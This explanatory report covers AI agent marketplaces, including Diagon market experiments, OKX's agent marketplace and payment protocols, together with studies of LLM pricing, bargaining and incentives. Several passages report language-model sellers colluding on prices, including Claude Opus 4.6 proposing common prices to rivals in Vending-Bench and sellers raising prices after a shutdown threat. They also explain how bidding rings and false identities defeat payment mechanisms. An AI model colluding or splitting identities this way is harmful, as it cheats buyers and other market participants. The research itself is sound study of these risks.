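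Settlement worked less well than production. Buyers recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but their payments hardly tracked quality between those extremes. For work that scored above 0 and below 0.5 on a scale up to 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. For 14% of the work that scored at least 0.5, the buyer paid less than 95% of the winning bid. Some of these cuts may have been reasonable, since a result that scores 0.5 leaves a lot to improve, but contractors could not appeal the unreasonable ones.

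The remedy depends on the cause. A buyer that underpays out of greed will stop if its reputation suffers enough, but one that can't tell good work from bad will keep making mistakes even as its reputation suffers. Four of the five models were the light, inexpensive versions in their families. Stronger models might judge work better, but they might also deliver work whose faults are harder to see.

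Trading partners formed relationships. When one agent bought from another, the second also bought from the first far more often than the 8% expected from random trading. Buyers that paid a larger share of the bids also tended to end up richer (correlation 0.438). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the market gradually pushes out buyers that pay unfairly. That may be right, but the same correlation could appear even if reputation had no effect, because a better model might both judge work more accurately and earn more as a contractor.

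### Changing the rules of the market

Liu and colleagues saw the largest effect when they told agents which model family they were dealing with. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected. Each family had one agent for each skill, so a buyer that stayed within its family usually had one specialist to choose from instead of five. A platform might disclose more useful information by showing an agent's results on similar tasks instead of its model's name.

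Instructions to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment disputes. This fits the idea that many disputes came from poor judgement, because telling a buyer to be honest doesn't help it recognise good work. Instructions to be adversarial coincided with less trade between families.

In a third variation, the market removed three agents every three rounds instead of one every six. That allowed up to 24 removals over 24 rounds in a market of 25 agents, compared with 4 under the normal rule. Quality and wealth both fell severely. This is consistent with the repeated-trade condition, since an agent that expects to disappear has less reason to protect its record. But rapid replacement also breaks up trading relationships and brings in unfamiliar agents, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

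Liu and colleagues did not vary the guaranteed half of the price, so they could not show whether a different share would lead to fairer payments. Because a single task can take up to 15 minutes, the system reused the earlier output whenever the same combination of task, model and skill came up again, though the agents still made every decision afresh. Reuse makes the runs easier to compare, but it removes much of the luck in real work, where a contractor that succeeded last week may fail at the same job today. It also makes it harder to tell whether an agent gets better or worse at the work as it gains experience in the market.

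### The OKX marketplace

OKX launched a beta marketplace for agents on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), developers can list agents with their services and prices, and agents can post tasks for other agents. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. OKX's announcement describes escrow for complex work and immediate payment per call for standard services. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) names the intended users as developers of cryptocurrency applications and people who run a business alone.

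OKX (2026) sets out three roles in its instructions for the task marketplace. A user agent publishes a task and reviews the result, a service provider does the work, and evaluator agents vote if the two disagree. The agents can negotiate, deliver and settle without asking their owners at each step.

The evaluators vote by commit-reveal, in which each submits a locked vote and opens it later, so none can copy another's answer. This preserves independent judgement only if the evaluators were already independent. If three evaluators are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three run the same model and fail on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

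Evaluators also need a reason to read the work. In its guide for new users, OKX mentions staking, which means locking up money as a deposit. Suppose it costs an evaluator $3 to check a delivery properly, and an evaluator that votes carelessly has a 20% chance of losing its stake. Careful checking then saves money on average only if the stake is more than $15. But if a platform takes the stake from everyone in the minority, an evaluator may try to guess how the others will vote instead of deciding who is right.

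It is unclear whether the escrow was working when the marketplace opened. The announcement describes it in the present tense, but an earlier OKX post, *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, lists escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, published the day after the launch, does the same. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names GenLayer as a partner contributing the infrastructure for disputes.

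The marketplace's first services had little need for a way to judge delivered work. The security firm CertiK sells checks of cryptocurrency wallets and tokens, and CoinAnk sells market data by the query. A customer can try either one cheaply and stop if the answers are poor. Their sales would be weak evidence of how the marketplace handles a $2,000 software project.

OKX gives each agent one identity that collects reputation from both kinds of payment, so a new provider can build a record quickly with small jobs. That record may not be enough for large jobs, where the gain from cheating is greater. A provider that earns $50 a month from price queries risks little income by cheating on a $2,000 job. Buyers should look for a record in jobs of similar size, or ask for a deposit. According to the guide, users who have registered an agent can ask for a list of providers ranked by sales. This ranking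 favours providers that are already popular and doesn't show how many customers were satisfied.

Later signs of activity are indirect. OKX held a competition for people who build services on the marketplace, with $100,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, according to HackQuest's *OKX.AI Genesis Hackathon*. Some early services may owe more to the prizes than to demand. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task* lists about 2,600 installations of the task marketplace's instructions by September, but a developer can install them without trading. Neither OKX nor any independent researcher appears to have published the number of completed jobs, the share that ended in a dispute or how often the evaluators sided with the buyer. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the voting works.

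### What a payment protocol guarantees

A payment protocol is a set of technical rules for requesting, authorising and making a payment. Many agents use one called x402, named after the web's error code for "payment required". An agent asks for a service, learns the price and signs an authorisation. A payment service then checks the signature and transfers the money.

Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, a guide from the operators of another blockchain, lists x402 beside two other tools. The registry links an agent to its public keys and address, a signing standard shows which key signed a request, and x402 handles the payment. Together they can establish who made the request, who was paid and how much, but none of them checks the service that was paid for.

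Suppose the booking contractor's agent pays a service 5 cents to check a payment address for fraud. The service reports that the address is safe, and the agent sends $500 to a thief. The protocol has worked correctly, because the 5 cents went from the right account to the right service with a valid signature. The contractor's complaint is about the answer, and to pursue it he needs records of the request, the response and any promise the service made about its accuracy.

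A valid signature proves only that somebody with the agent's key approved the payment. The owner may not have wanted it, since the agent may have misread its instructions or accepted a false invoice. Owners can reduce this risk by setting spending limits or requiring their approval for large sums.

Under OKX's terms for developers, according to an unofficial copy, the payment service cannot change, reverse or refund a payment once somebody has submitted a signed authorisation. The seller therefore doesn't have to worry that the buyer will take the money back after delivery. But a buyer who receives bad work has to persuade the seller to send a separate payment back, unless the money was in an escrow that somebody else could refuse to release.

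## Collusion, false identities and unequal bargaining power

The auctions and sharing rules described earlier assume that each agent acts alone and under one name. Participants who break either condition can take money from the buyer or from other participants. A valid signature does not show whether two bidders have agreed on their prices or whether one owner controls both.

### Bidding rings

In the earlier second-price auction between testers with costs of $30, $45 and $60, the cheapest tester won and received $45. If the $45 tester agrees not to bid, the winner receives $60 instead, and the two could split the extra $15 evenly. The buyer pays $15 more for the same test. If the $60 tester stays out as well, the price rises to the buyer's limit.

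The second-price rule makes honest bidding the best strategy for an agent acting alone, but it also makes this ring stable by removing the incentive to break the agreement. If the $45 tester takes its $7.50 and then bids anyway, it can win only by bidding below $30, and it would then be paid $30 for work that costs it $45. Under a first-price rule, the winner would have to bid about $59 to collect the extra money, so the $45 tester could break the agreement, bid $58 and make $13.

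An agent can even demand a share when it can't do the work at a competitive price. The $60 tester could threaten to bid $31. The bid would lose, so it would cost the tester nothing, but it would cut the winner's pay from $45 to $31. The winner would rather pay the tester a few dollars to stay out of the auction, much as Coase's farmer might pay a neighbour to keep fewer cattle.

The buyer can limit the damage by setting a reserve price. With a reserve of $50, the two-member ring gains $5 instead of $15. More bidders also help. A fourth tester with a cost of $47 would cut the ring's gain to $2, unless that tester joined the ring.

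### Experiments with language-model sellers

Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects the others to match a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. Researchers have mostly tested it in posted-price markets, where several agents sell similar products and customers divide their purchases according to price.

Many of these experiments follow the design of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each sees all recent prices and its own sales and profit, and is told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions do not mention collusion, and the agents can communicate only through their prices. The first runs used GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79. The competitive price, at which neither seller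 gains by changing its own price alone, was $1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would have charged $1.92.

The same researchers had also tested first-price auctions in 2024, with two GPT-4 agents bidding for an item worth the same to both. Competition should have left them almost no profit. Bidders told in their prompt that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%. An auctioneer may therefore lose money because of one sentence in the bidders' prompts, which the auctioneer cannot see.

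Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and tested eleven combinations of models behind them, each in 20 runs of 200 periods. The sellers again had no way to communicate and no instruction to collude. Lee measured the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers captured, where 0% means competition and 100% means a perfect cartel.

| Model behind all four sellers | Share of the extra profit | Average price (competitive 1.33, monopoly 2.05) |
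|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | −15% | 2.62 |

GPT-5 Nano's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because it competed. All four models were the cheapest versions available and ran with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

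In Lee's detailed records, some of the high prices seem to have come from inertia. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting. When a rival undercut them after that, they lowered their own price in the next period only about a fifth of the time, whereas a human cartel usually relies on the threat of such punishment. In four Gemini runs the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

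The number of sellers matters too. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested DeepSeek-R1 agents that were instructed to plan for the long run and could not communicate. With two sellers, prices were 22% above the competitive level; with three, 36%; with four, 11%; and with five, 3%. A buyer should not rely on these exact numbers, since Lee's four Claude sellers priced about 44% above the competitive level.

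Agents can collude more easily when they can talk to each other. *Vending-Bench* is a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in the simulation. The model later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

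*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers with and without a chat channel. Five sellers each valued one lot of metal at $80, and five buyers each valued it at $100. The prompt did not suggest using the chat to collude. With GPT-4.1, which newer models have surpassed, the average trade price was $90.52 with chat and $87.71 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sellers with chat earned less in total, presumably because they held out for high prices and made fewer trades.

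Pressure from management had a larger effect. When the chief executive threatened in a message to shut down sellers that did not maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was reading the chat lowered it to $86.24, but sellers that received both messages still traded at $96.16. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that each seller can sell only one lot per round, so undercutting a rival gains it nothing, and the experiment cannot show whether competition would have broken the sellers' agreement.

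In other experiments, researchers explicitly ask agents to cooperate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) prompted two bidders to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish a rival that exploited them. The bidders settled on low bids within ten rounds. The result suggests that agents can carry out such a plan, but it is not evidence that they would devise one themselves.

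### Copies of one model

Little evidence so far supports the conjecture that copies of a model might collude more easily because each can predict what the others will do. The conjecture is plausible, and Lee started from it.

| Experiment | Copies of one model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, share of the extra profit | 40% on average | 31% on average |
| Keppo and colleagues, price above competitive level | 22% | 21% (a larger and a smaller model) |
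| Agrawal and colleagues, average trade price | $91.44 (GPT-4.1), $88.63 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | $89.37 |

The difference between Lee's two averages could easily be due to chance, and the results behind them vary widely. In markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers, the sellers captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did with only its own copies. In markets with one seller on each of the four models, they captured only 2%. A buyer who invites bids from two different providers therefore can't assume that they will compete harder than two copies of the same model.

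Prices fell more when the agents had different goals or information. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one that pursued only immediate profit, the price was 10% above the competitive level. When one seller had less access to past prices than the other, the price was 7% above it. So two copies of the same model with different instructions may compete harder than two different models with the same instructions.

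These studies don't establish how copies of the same model behave when they know they are dealing with copies. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee told their agents what was setting the rival's price. In the Diagon market, agents that learned each other's model family traded much less with other families, but that result is about how agents choose trading partners rather than whether they collude on price.

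### Breaking up collusion

The simplest countermeasure is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a market where two sellers chose how much to produce of several goods and could collude by each leaving some goods to the other. Across 90 runs, a ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to an instruction to avoid collusion, so the effect of a ban seems to depend on the model and the market.

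Enforcement worked better. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a program that checked the public results of each round and imposed penalties from a published list, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Such a program only works if it has access to the results and the owners cannot avoid the penalties. A marketplace can arrange both more easily than a single buyer can.

A marketplace can also show sellers less about their rivals. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated the probabilities with which they charged different prices. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so hiding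 rivals' prices may not fully explain the result. Still, publishing every losing bid helps a bidding ring check that its members have kept to their agreement.

Replacing the agents breaks up collusion but may not help the buyer. *Sticky Collusion* reports a pilot experiment on markets with two sellers, both running on GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Three of five markets became collusive. Prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 of the following periods when both sellers stayed, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. The new sellers opened with prices above even the monopoly level, so collusion ended without prices becoming competitive.

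*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) looks for ways to adapt measures that work against human cartels, such as leniency for members who confess. In the ring of testers, the $45 tester earns $7.50 by staying out, while the buyer overpays by $15. A $10 reward for proof of the ring would make the tester better off reporting it and still save the buyer $5. But sellers that keep prices high without exchanging messages leave no such proof.

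### One agent under several names

An owner can also pretend to be several participants. Suppose two agents are both needed for a job worth $90. Under the Shapley value, each receives $45. If one of them poses as two agents, the team seems to have three essential members, and each is paid $30. The agent with two identities then gets $60 and its partner gets $30. A tester could do this by registering one identity to run the tests and another to write the report.

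*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives the general formula. If n agents are all essential and one of them uses k names, its share is:

k ÷ (n + k − 1)

When two agents share a $90 job and one partner uses a single name, the other can get $67.50 by using three names or $72 by using four. The partner can do the same, and if each uses two names, each gets $45 again. The same work proves that no rule can both pay the reported names their exact Shapley shares and remove the incentive for an agent to split itself into several names.

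*Coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (2005), by Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, studies the use of false names in jobs that groups of agents do together. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) explains that a list of what each group is worth is not enough to analyse this kind of manipulation. The list gives the value of a team with a test runner and a report writer, but it doesn't show that one agent could do both jobs.

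An agent gains by splitting into several identities when those identities depend on each other, but it can lose when they could replace each other. Suppose a builder and a tester share a $60 job and receive $30 each. If the tester poses as two interchangeable testers, each name receives $10, so the tester loses $10. Interchangeable agents gain by merging instead. Two real testers who pose as one raise their combined pay from $20 to $30, at the builder's expense.

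Auctions have the same weakness when a job has several parts. Suppose one agent can build an application for $30 and test it for $30, and its only rival offers the whole job for $80. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism pays the agent $80. If the agent enters its two parts under different names, each name receives $50, which is the rival's $80 minus the other name's $30. The agent then collects $100, or $20 more than the rival asked. An extra name is useless in an auction for a single task, because another bid can only lower the price.

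### Identity checks and entry deposits

A platform can remove the gain from splitting by paying one share per owner, but to do this it has to know which names belong to the same owner. A registry of cryptographic keys is not enough, since an owner can create any number of keys. The platform must tie each name to something scarce, such as a registered company or a verified person. Even then, an owner can use a friend's company, and identity checks don't stop separate owners from colluding.

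An entry fee deters false identities without anyone needing to know which agent is behind each name. In the $90 job, an agent gains $15 by using a second name, so a fee of $16 per name makes this unprofitable. The fee would have to rise with the value of the job, because a second name gains the agent $1,500 on a job worth $9,000. Honest agents pay the fee too, and a team of small specialists would pay far more than a single large contractor.

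A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest agents, but somebody has to detect the cheating. Suppose the platform discovers a false name 25% of the time, pays the agent its proper $45 and keeps the deposit. Splitting then stops being profitable when:

0.25 × deposit ≥ 0.75 × $15

deposit ≥ $45

If the platform detects half of the false names, $15 is enough. It could look for names that always work together, but this check would also flag two honest specialists who like working together.

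### Stronger and weaker negotiators

A deal can be lopsided even when each agent acts alone under its real name. In the booking example, the owner of the better negotiator may get most of the $20 surplus. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studies this with language models that haggle over real consumer products, one acting for the buyer and the other for the seller. The aim is to find out what can go wrong when people let agents decide for them.

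Other experiments show roughly how much the choice of model can matter. In the metal market of Agrawal and colleagues, sellers on GPT-4.1 traded at an average of $91.44 and sellers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $88.63. The $2.81 gap is 14% of the $20 that buyer and seller had to divide, though it could partly be chance. The Claude sellers were more willing to compromise, a difference in style that costs the owner money whether or not the model is weaker at other work.

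Lee's mixed markets show a similar gap among cheap models. When two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek earned about 22% more because it sold more, at a price that Gemini's high opening offer had helped keep up. An owner who chose between these selling agents by the price they charged would pick the one that earned less.

A good alternative protects an owner better than a good negotiator does. If the contractor can buy an equally good test elsewhere for $15, it should not pay more than that, however well the tester negotiates. The owner can write that limit into the agent's instructions, or have the software block any higher payment.

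Owners may still spend too much on negotiating strength. Suppose a stronger model costs 50 cents more per negotiation and moves the price by $2 in its owner's favour. Either owner gains $1.50 by upgrading alone. If both upgrade, the price returns to where it was and each is 50 cents worse off. Neither will downgrade alone, because that would save 50 cents but lose $2.

### Equal starting budgets

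Wealth is another source of bargaining power. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same starting amount of a special currency, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as specialised tools or priority for urgent tasks. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction with equal budgets as a standard of fair distribution. The result should pass his envy test, which requires that no user prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

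Suppose Ann and Ben each start with 100 units. They value a priority slot and a testing tool as follows, measured in the same units:

| | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority slot | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Testing tool | 30 | 50 | 30 |

Ann buys the slot and has 50 units left, which together are worth 130 to her. Ben's tool and remaining 70 units would be worth only 100 to her. Ben values his own tool and units at 120 and would value Ann's slot and units at 110, so neither envies the other.

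Equal budgets prevent a rich owner from outbidding everyone else, but only if nobody can buy more currency with ordinary money. They also depend on identity checks, since a user who registers twice would start with 200 units.

Agents can still differ in skill. If Ben's agent carelessly pays 60 for the tool instead of 30, his position is worth only 90 to him, and he would rather have Ann's, although both started with the same budget. A second-price rule would help with single items because an agent can bid honestly without guessing what others will bid, but it still has to know what the item is worth to its user. A platform could give everyone the same bidding agent, but users who explain their needs clearly would get better results from it.

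## What the mechanisms assume about agents' goals

A deposit deters cheating only if the agent that would lose it, or somebody who controls that agent, minds losing money. Bonuses, fines and auction prices depend on the same thing. In all, the payment mechanisms make four assumptions about agents:

- The agent values money.
- It would give up any other goal for a large enough sum. Quasi-linear utility builds this in by adding money to the value of the outcome.
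- It knows what its work costs.
- Its preferences are stable, so rewording an offer does not change its answer.

An agent that knows its costs can still bid badly. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments in which agents divided a project's budget between its tasks. The agents could predict how much each task needed but did not always find the best division from those predictions. A conventional algorithm using the agents' estimates preserved more of the project's quality, and its advantage grew as the budget shrank. An owner could likewise have the agent estimate its costs and have ordinary software calculate the bid.

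Unstable preferences can cost an owner money even if each choice looks reasonable. Suppose a tester's agent would pay $1 to swap a website job for a database job when the offer stresses speed, and $1 to swap back when the offer stresses quality. Another agent could alternate the two wordings and collect $2 a round.

### Four meanings of "goal"

Whether an agent values money depends on its "goal", a word people use for at least four things: the instructions in its prompt, the dispositions the model acquired in training, its owner's interest and its provider's profit. A payment can change one of these without changing the others.

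Suppose the shopkeeper in the booking example offers the $25 bonus for a working application. The developer has told his agent to finish quickly and use few tokens. He pays the provider a flat subscription, so the provider pays for the $10 of computing that careful work needs. He is away for the weekend and has not seen the offer.

| Meaning of "goal" | What it favours | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
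| Owner's interest | Earning more from the job | Careful work now brings him $10 more on average |
| Instructions | Speed and few tokens | None until he rewrites them |
| Trained dispositions | Whatever care the model takes by default | None, because the model's training is over |
| Provider's profit | Little computing for a flat fee | None, because the bonus goes to the developer |

If the agent follows its instructions, it works carelessly and the application works half the time. The shopkeeper then keeps 0.5 × ($100 − $25) = $37.50 on average. She would have kept $50 without a bonus and expected to keep $67.50 with one. The bonus is the right size and would have persuaded the developer, but it did not affect the part of the system that decides how carefully to work.

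When the developer returns, he can tell the agent to test everything. The bonus then works if the model follows the new instruction and the provider's usage limits allow the extra computing. To predict whether a bonus will work, a buyer therefore needs to know who receives it and whether that party controls the agent's effort.

### The case for treating agents as profit-seekers

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend modelling an AI agent as if it maximised payment minus cost, though they acknowledge that its goals come from several sources, some of which conflict. Most providers are companies that try to maximise profit, and their agents may come to do the same, either by design or because they absorb the company's aims in training. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also point to growing evidence that agents can understand and react to economic incentives. They call the assumption of rational agents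 "future-proof" because they expect it to describe agents better as models improve.

They concede that this partly conflates agents with their providers. The conflation does little harm when the provider sells results, as with a recruiting agent whose provider earns a fee for each hire. The provider also chooses the model and how much computing it uses, so the fee can improve the work even if money doesn't motivate the model. The conflation matters more when the money goes to an independent owner, as in the booking example, or is supposed to go only to the agent.

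Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) for the claim that agents react to incentives. That paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argues that experiments on language models can help economists understand people, because the models have absorbed a great deal of social information and are in effect computational models of humans. Such a model may correctly predict that a worker will leave for a higher wage, yet not work harder for a higher wage itself. Still, developers train models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and a model that imitates people in a simulation might also imitate them on the job.

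Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also cite as evidence the decline in Claude Code's work after Anthropic changed its thinking and effort settings. They infer that the savings raised Anthropic's profit. That is plausible for customers on a subscription, but shorter answers bring in less profit from customers who pay by the token, unless Anthropic can sell the freed computing capacity to someone else.

Anthropic changed the settings and the agent worked within them, so any profit motive was the company's. The incident supports the view that a provider's interests can affect the quality of the work, which is reason enough to consider outcome-based contracts with providers. It does not show that the agent would have tried harder for a bonus. To test that, researchers have to hold the model and its settings fixed and change only the bonus.

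### Promised money and the quality of work

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, ran such a test with 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving a small Sudoku. Each model did every task 20 times under each of five prompts. Some prompts promised 50 cents for every correct answer, and some told the model it was a human participant.

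| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with no mention of money | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| 50 cents per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human participant, 50 cents per correct answer | 68.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Each row averages 3,680 answers, so an average effect of more than about three percentage points would very likely have been detected. For most combinations of model and task, the promise changed at most two answers in 20, in no consistent direction, so strong responses to money in some models were not being cancelled out by opposite responses in others.

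Belotti and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes the computing behind each answer. Many recent models write out a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before they answer, and the length affects both the cost and the quality. But this experiment left the models little room to do more. The researchers set the adjustable models to high effort, limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, and asked in all five prompts for answers as accurate as possible. A promise of money can't add much if a model is already following instructions to do its best.

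Their cost figures show how payment could affect the work if it went to a person using the models. Suppose somebody secretly uses a model to do the tasks in an online experiment that pays 25 cents per correct answer. Twenty attempts at a task would earn a profit of between $2.66 and $3.92, depending on the model. A person who used one model for everything would get at most 82.5% of the answers right, but one who picked the best model for each task would get 93.1%. The difference is worth about 53 cents per 20 attempts, before computing costs. Payment can therefore improve the work by giving the person a reason to choose better models, even though it has no effect on any model's accuracy.

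Writing offers a fairer test, because a model can put more or less effort into an essay. Researchers asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. The choices formed consistent rankings, which usually placed saving more lives above saving fewer. The researchers then told each model that good work on a persuasive essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation from Chinese would bring about an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the results. No model reliably wrote better for the outcomes it had preferred, even when told that 1,000 lives depended on the work.

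As a control, the researchers kept the outcome the same and added an explicit plea for as much care and effort as possible. The plea improved the writing in all four kinds of task, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. A strongly worded plea had made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, where the models already seemed to do their best. The same may be true of the tasks in *Artificial Effort*, which have exact answers, and may explain why promised money made no difference there. But the writing results show that a model can consistently choose one outcome over another without working harder to achieve it.

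Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on the other side in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when they asked again. When a model had to choose between two tasks, the task it chose consistently was rated 12 points higher on average than the other. Higher ratings also went with better work (correlation 0.33 for ratings given before the task).

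That correlation does not show that motivation improved the work. Some of the tasks were ones a language model cannot do, such as physical actions, or cannot finish, such as counting to a billion. A model that rates these tasks low and then does them badly may simply be predicting what it can do.

Nahum and colleagues also added short statements before the tasks. A promise of $1,000 made the models more likely to choose a task, but its effect on the quality of the work varied by model. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it. Statements that a task was meaningless or futile reliably made the work worse. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer ones may respond differently.

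These results are easier to reconcile if a model treats such statements as hints about what the user wants. It would then read "There is no point in trying" as an instruction to do less, and a plea for care as an instruction to do more. An offer of money gives the model little information about how to do the work, but may indicate which of two tasks the user thinks is more important. If so, a buyer who wants better work from an agent should ask for it clearly before offering to pay more.

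### Bargaining with stated payoffs

Bargaining games test whether a model tries to maximise its own payoff, not whether it works harder. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the first player should offer almost nothing. People usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum.

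In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tried the game with six models and sums between $10 and $10,000. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
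| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Only GPT-5 mini comes close to the theoretical answer. An owner who let Llama 3.2 divide $100 would keep $32.10 on average. If the other side would have accepted $25, he could have kept $75, so using the model would cost him $42.90. Rejection appears as the main danger in many of the models' written explanations. One Mistral response, for example, recommended that the proposer keep only $1 of $10. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite makes them poor negotiators for a company that wants profit.

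DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models offered a smaller share of the money as the sum grew, and Gemma offered a larger one. In theory, a player that maximises its payoff should offer the same tiny share of $10,000 as of $10. The wording had an even larger effect: by Araujo and Uhlig's estimate, Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played on its own behalf, but only 20% when it advised a person. A contract designer who took the 92% offer as the model's preference would badly mispredict how it acts for an owner.

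*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten models' offers in the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse, and the dictator game, where they cannot. A proposer that cares about its payoff should offer at least as much when the other side can refuse. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game, while the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, offered more in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to pure self-interest, almost always giving nothing in the dictator game.

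The sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees (about $2,400), and only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily offered a smaller share as the sums grew. In half of the cases, Polachek and colleagues also told the models that they already had 493 rupees. Under quasi-linear utility, this should make no difference, because a rupee is worth the same to an agent whether it is rich or poor. Yet nine of the ten models offered less when told they had this money, though in three of those the effect was very small.

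These games paid no real money, and the prompts did not tell the models to maximise their earnings, so a model asked how much to propose and why has to infer whether the user wants profit, fairness or a safe deal. Malenfant's game did state the payoffs, and the models ranged from GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed them closely, to Fable 5, which helped its partner even at a loss. Muse Spark 1.1 was in between, helping in most cases whatever its share of the reward, but about 23 percentage points more often when its share was high.

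An experimenter can also write the goal into the prompt. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives agents different objective functions, some of which mirror people's concern for others. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people instructed agents to negotiate for them. Their personalities affected the agents' behaviour through the instructions, and fair splits were common. An owner who doesn't specify a goal may therefore get the model's default sense of fairness, and even a specified goal may come with habits the owner passed on unintentionally.

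An agent with a fixed goal may still pursue it badly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models bargain over quantities and payments in a supply chain where only the buyer knew the demand for the goods. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations. An agent that accepts a loss also reaches agreement, so Liang and Xu compare each result with the theoretical equilibrium to see whether the agent created value, gave it away to the other side or destroyed it. More capable models created more value. If the experiment had not fixed the agents' goals, it would be hard to tell whether an agent that gave value away was generous or incompetent.

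### A promise, a balance and a reward in training

Money promised in a prompt can influence a model's answer only as text. The model has no account to receive the 50 cents and usually no later chance to spend them. Its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are the same after the task whether or not it earned the money. The experiments with promised money therefore show little about payments that have consequences for the agent.

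A balance that an agent can spend can give it a reason to earn money even if it doesn't value money for its own sake. Suppose a testing agent's only goal is to complete as many tests as possible. It has $5 left in its account and needs $8 of computing for its next job. If careful work now earns a $4 bonus, the agent has a reason to work carefully, because the bonus would let it run that job. It loses this reason if the owner automatically refills the account.

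A market can favour profitable agents even if none of them pursues profit. In the Diagon experiment, the market regularly removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Over enough rounds, such a rule would fill a market with agents whose habits happen to earn money.

A reward in training, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour whether or not any prompt mentions money, because the training program increases the tendencies that led to high rewards. Learning algorithms generally adjust this way. Sreenivas and Larson used a simple learning algorithm as the contractor. They also let one act as the buyer and choose the contract, and both sides settled close to the theoretical equilibrium.

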